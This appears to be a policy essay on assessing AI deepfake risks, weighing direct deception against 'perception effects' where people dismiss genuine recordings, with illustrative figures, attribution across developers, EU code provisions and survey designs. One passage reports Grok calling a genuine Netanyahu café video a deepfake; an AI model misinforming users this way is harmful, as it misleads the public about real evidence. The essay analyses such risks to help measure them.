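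Real inputs would be much less certain. Platforms and broadcasters can usually say how many people saw something, but the share who change their minds has to be estimated from experiments that may not resemble the case. In the study by Ternovski and colleagues, a warning placed directly above a real video raised the share who thought it was fake by 11 percentage points. A news story that people heard days earlier probably has a far smaller effect, so using that figure here, which would give 66,000 rejections, would probably be a large overestimate.

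An assessment should therefore give ranges. If the small fake might mislead between 0.5% and 10% of its viewers, the direct count is between 250 and 5,000. If the coverage makes between 0.2% and 4% of its audience reject the true report, the perception count is between 1,200 and 24,000. These ranges overlap, so the assessor shouldn't claim to know which effect is larger. The EU code allows companies to express a risk as a range, a score or a description in words.

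### Why the larger number may not be the larger harm

Counting changed beliefs treats them all as equally bad. In the first case, perception effects do more total harm only if being misled is, on average, less than 12 times as harmful as rejecting the true report.

The direct harm could easily be more serious than that. If the fake were a cloned voice asking for money, and the 1,000 people it misled lost $500 each, the total loss would be $500,000. If the 12,000 others hung up on a genuine call from their bank and spent ten minutes ringing back, they would lose 2,000 hours, worth $40,000 at $20 an hour. The direct harm would be over 12 times greater, although it affected far fewer people.

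Duration can also change which harm is larger. If 12,000 people each reject a true report for one week, they spend a total of 84,000 days in error. If the 1,000 people who believed the fake kept believing it for three months, they would spend about 90,000. Few experiments follow people long enough to measure these durations, and an assessor who assumed that both effects lasted equally long could get the comparison wrong.

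But even a short-lived belief can cause harm that nobody can undo. A voter who believes a false message about polling hours may learn the truth that evening, after the polls have closed. Perception effects can be just as irreversible. Someone who dismisses a real flood warning as an AI hoax, even for an hour, could die. Under the EU code, companies should already consider how quickly a risk could materialise and how hard it would be to reverse, so they could ask the same questions about both kinds of effect.

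An assessment is more useful if it separately reports the number of people affected and the harm's seriousness, duration and reversibility. A single combined score would depend heavily on how the assessor weighed a lost vote against lost money or a week of unjustified doubt. Separate reporting lets readers who disagree with those weights apply their own.

### How much of the doubt can one model cause?

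A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm that model would add. For direct effects, researchers can compare people who used it with people who didn't. General doubt about recordings is harder to trace to one model, and one more model may add very little to it, because the doubt comes from all the tools that make fakes and from what politicians, journalists and AI companies say about them.

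Suppose three companies offer video models, all equally useful to forgers. If none were available, nobody would reject a true report for fear that AI had faked it. With any one available, 8,000 people would, with any two, 11,000, and with all three, 12,000.

Each company can correctly argue that withdrawing its own model would prevent only 1,000 rejections, because forgers would use the other two models. But if each company counts only those 1,000, the three assessments together will omit 9,000 of the 12,000 rejections. Dividing the total equally would assign 4,000 to each company. The lower figure is right for a company deciding whether to act alone, but the higher one is better for deciding how much each company should contribute to a shared remedy, such as a service that authenticates disputed recordings.

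Google's framework uses two baselines. It sets its threshold for manipulation by measuring harm relative to a world without generative AI. If the threshold covered this kind of doubt, that comparison would give 8,000 rejections for one model in the example. When Google considers releasing a model that has reached the threshold, it can also consider what other companies' public models already do, which could reduce the figure to 1,000. Both baselines are useful, but readers need to know which one an assessor chose.

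The EU AI Act makes attribution harder still, because it requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Doubt that comes partly from ordinary editing software and political speeches might not qualify, however much harm it did. Doubt caused by a new ability could qualify, for example if a model were the first that could convincingly imitate someone throughout a live video call.

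But some perception effects are easy to trace to one model. When Grok called Benjamin Netanyahu's genuine café video a deepfake, it gave viewers a new reason to doubt the video. Developers could test for this before release by showing a chatbot several thousand verified recordings and counting how many it calls fake. This test would fit within the EU code, which already lists a model's tendency to produce misinformation as a source of risk.

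### Who could be responsible?

A person who knowingly calls real evidence fake is to blame for the lie, no matter what made the lie believable. It makes sense to hold each organisation responsible for the part of the wider doubt that it can change.

Developers can correct chatbots that wrongly call real footage fake, and can accurately describe how persuasive their models are. Platforms can tell researchers how many people saw a fake and how many saw posts about it, and can keep provenance records attached to uploaded recordings. Governments can pay for surveys and fast authentication, which benefit everyone but which no single company has much reason to fund. News organisations can report how far a fake spread and whether anyone has measured its effect.

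With so many sharing this responsibility, there is a danger that no one will take it up. At a meeting in April 2026, a speaker quoted in the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Meeting Summary 1 29 April FID AI and Media Workstream* (2026) said that no single legal remedy exists, and called for combining platform regulation, AI regulation, privacy law and criminal law. Few governments have a plan that could coordinate these measures. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* cites an OECD assessment of 23 countries in which strategies against disinformation were still the exception. The panel also wants governments to go beyond moderating content and address what makes disinformation profitable and persuasive.

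One body should at least collect the figures. In the EU, the obvious candidate is the European Commission's AI Office, because companies that sign the code already send it their risk reports. The office also met the signatories in July to discuss how information about the real-world use of models could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. That information would still come mostly from companies, so the office would also need to survey the public.

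### What to measure

The most basic measure compares the share of videos that people believe are fake with the share that actually are. Researchers could list every video of a national politician that passed 100,000 views in one month, choose 500 at random and check them. If 15 were fake, the estimated share would be 3%, with a likely range of roughly 2% to 5%. The researchers would then ask a sample of the public how many of every 100 such videos are fake.

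The size of the gap in any one month can be misleading. Experts will miss some fakes, so the checked share is a minimum, and people tend to guess too high when the true number is small. A change in the gap over several years would be more informative.

A second measure is how often people reject recordings that investigators have verified. Participants should judge fakes as well, as in tests of warnings. If each participant judged one real recording, researchers would need about 8,400 people in each of two surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in rejections from 30% to 32%. With 1,000 people in each, they would probably miss a rise of less than about four percentage points. In the invented comparison, a rise of two points produced 12,000 rejections, so an ordinary opinion poll could show no change while perception effects did considerable harm. Researchers would need fewer participants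 if each person judged several recordings.

Researchers should also track how long it takes to authenticate a disputed recording, and include disputes that remain unsettled. Otherwise, authentication would look faster when investigators gave up on the hardest cases. For example, if investigators settle six of ten disputes after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 days, and the other four are still open a month later, the median is 2.5 days for the settled cases but 6.5 days for all ten.

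The last measure is false denials as a share of the damaging recordings that journalists publish. If false denials and published recordings both double from one year to the next, false denial has not become a more common response. Researchers should list unresolved disputes separately, since some of those denials may be true.

None of these figures would show what caused a change. Rejections of real recordings might rise because of a new video model, a frightening news story or a bitter election. Researchers could learn more by comparing places where a fake received heavy coverage with similar places where it didn't.

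Companies could start using such measures without any change to the EU code, which already suggests surveys, social media monitoring and support for independent research. But nothing requires them to survey trust rather than test their own models, and testing models costs less.

### Objections to counting perception effects

Counting perception effects could become an excuse to neglect real manipulation, especially for companies with very persuasive chatbots, which would benefit if public fear were seen as the larger problem. Valenzuela and Herasimenka warn that current estimates of AI text's persuasiveness are probably too low, because most of the studies used fixed passages instead of conversations. They also describe a former French ambassador to Israel who shared a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv in March 2026. If an experienced diplomat can fall for a fake about the country where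 he served, it would be unwise to treat the direct effect of manipulation as a solved problem.

Assessors can limit this danger by reporting the two effects separately and never using one to offset the other. The small fake still misled 1,000 people, even though 12,000 others rejected a true report. A model that exceeds the limit for direct effects should still count as exceeding it, however large the perception effects are.

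Even with separate figures, a regulator with enough staff for one investigation still has to choose which harm to investigate. One practical reason to put direct effects first is that they more often have an identifiable culprit whom the regulator can stop.

Companies might also use perception effects against their critics. If talk about manipulation counts as a source of harm, a developer could accuse a researcher who exposes a dangerous model of damaging public trust. This worry is well founded because some of the harm does come from what people say about AI.

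Assessors should therefore separate exaggerated doubt from doubt that the facts justify. Suppose 5,000 of the 12,000 people would have rejected the true report even if they had known exactly how common fakes were. The fakes themselves caused those rejections, and exaggeration caused the other 7,000. A researcher who accurately describes what a model can do adds nothing to the 7,000, and may reduce it by replacing rumours with facts.

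Exaggeration is not a good reason to restrict speech. The EU code lists freedom of expression and information among the things that AI puts at risk, so a company that used its assessment to silence critics would add to the harms it is supposed to assess. Independent researchers should run the surveys and examine companies' own statements, because a developer can benefit when people think its product is powerful enough to sway a nation. These rules would help, but they couldn't stop a company from quoting an accurate figure about public fear in a press release that attacks its critics.

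A comparison made today may also become outdated as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. For the small fake to harm as many people as the coverage, the share it misleads would have to rise from 2% to 24%, which would take about 12 tenfold increases at that rate. This illustration is loose because the finding concerns agreement with a chatbot's arguments, not belief in a video. Developers can also make models more persuasive without more computing power by training them on whether they convinced people.

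Reach could change much sooner. If the small fake reached 60% of adults instead of 5%, the counts would be equal even if it were no more convincing. Perception effects could grow at the same time, since people would hear about the more persuasive models and the fakes that spread more widely.

An assessment should therefore state when its conclusion would change. The EU code already requires companies to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. For the small fake, the conclusion would change if it reached 60% of adults or misled 24% of those who saw it. Assessors could check both thresholds whenever a new model or new viewing figures came out.
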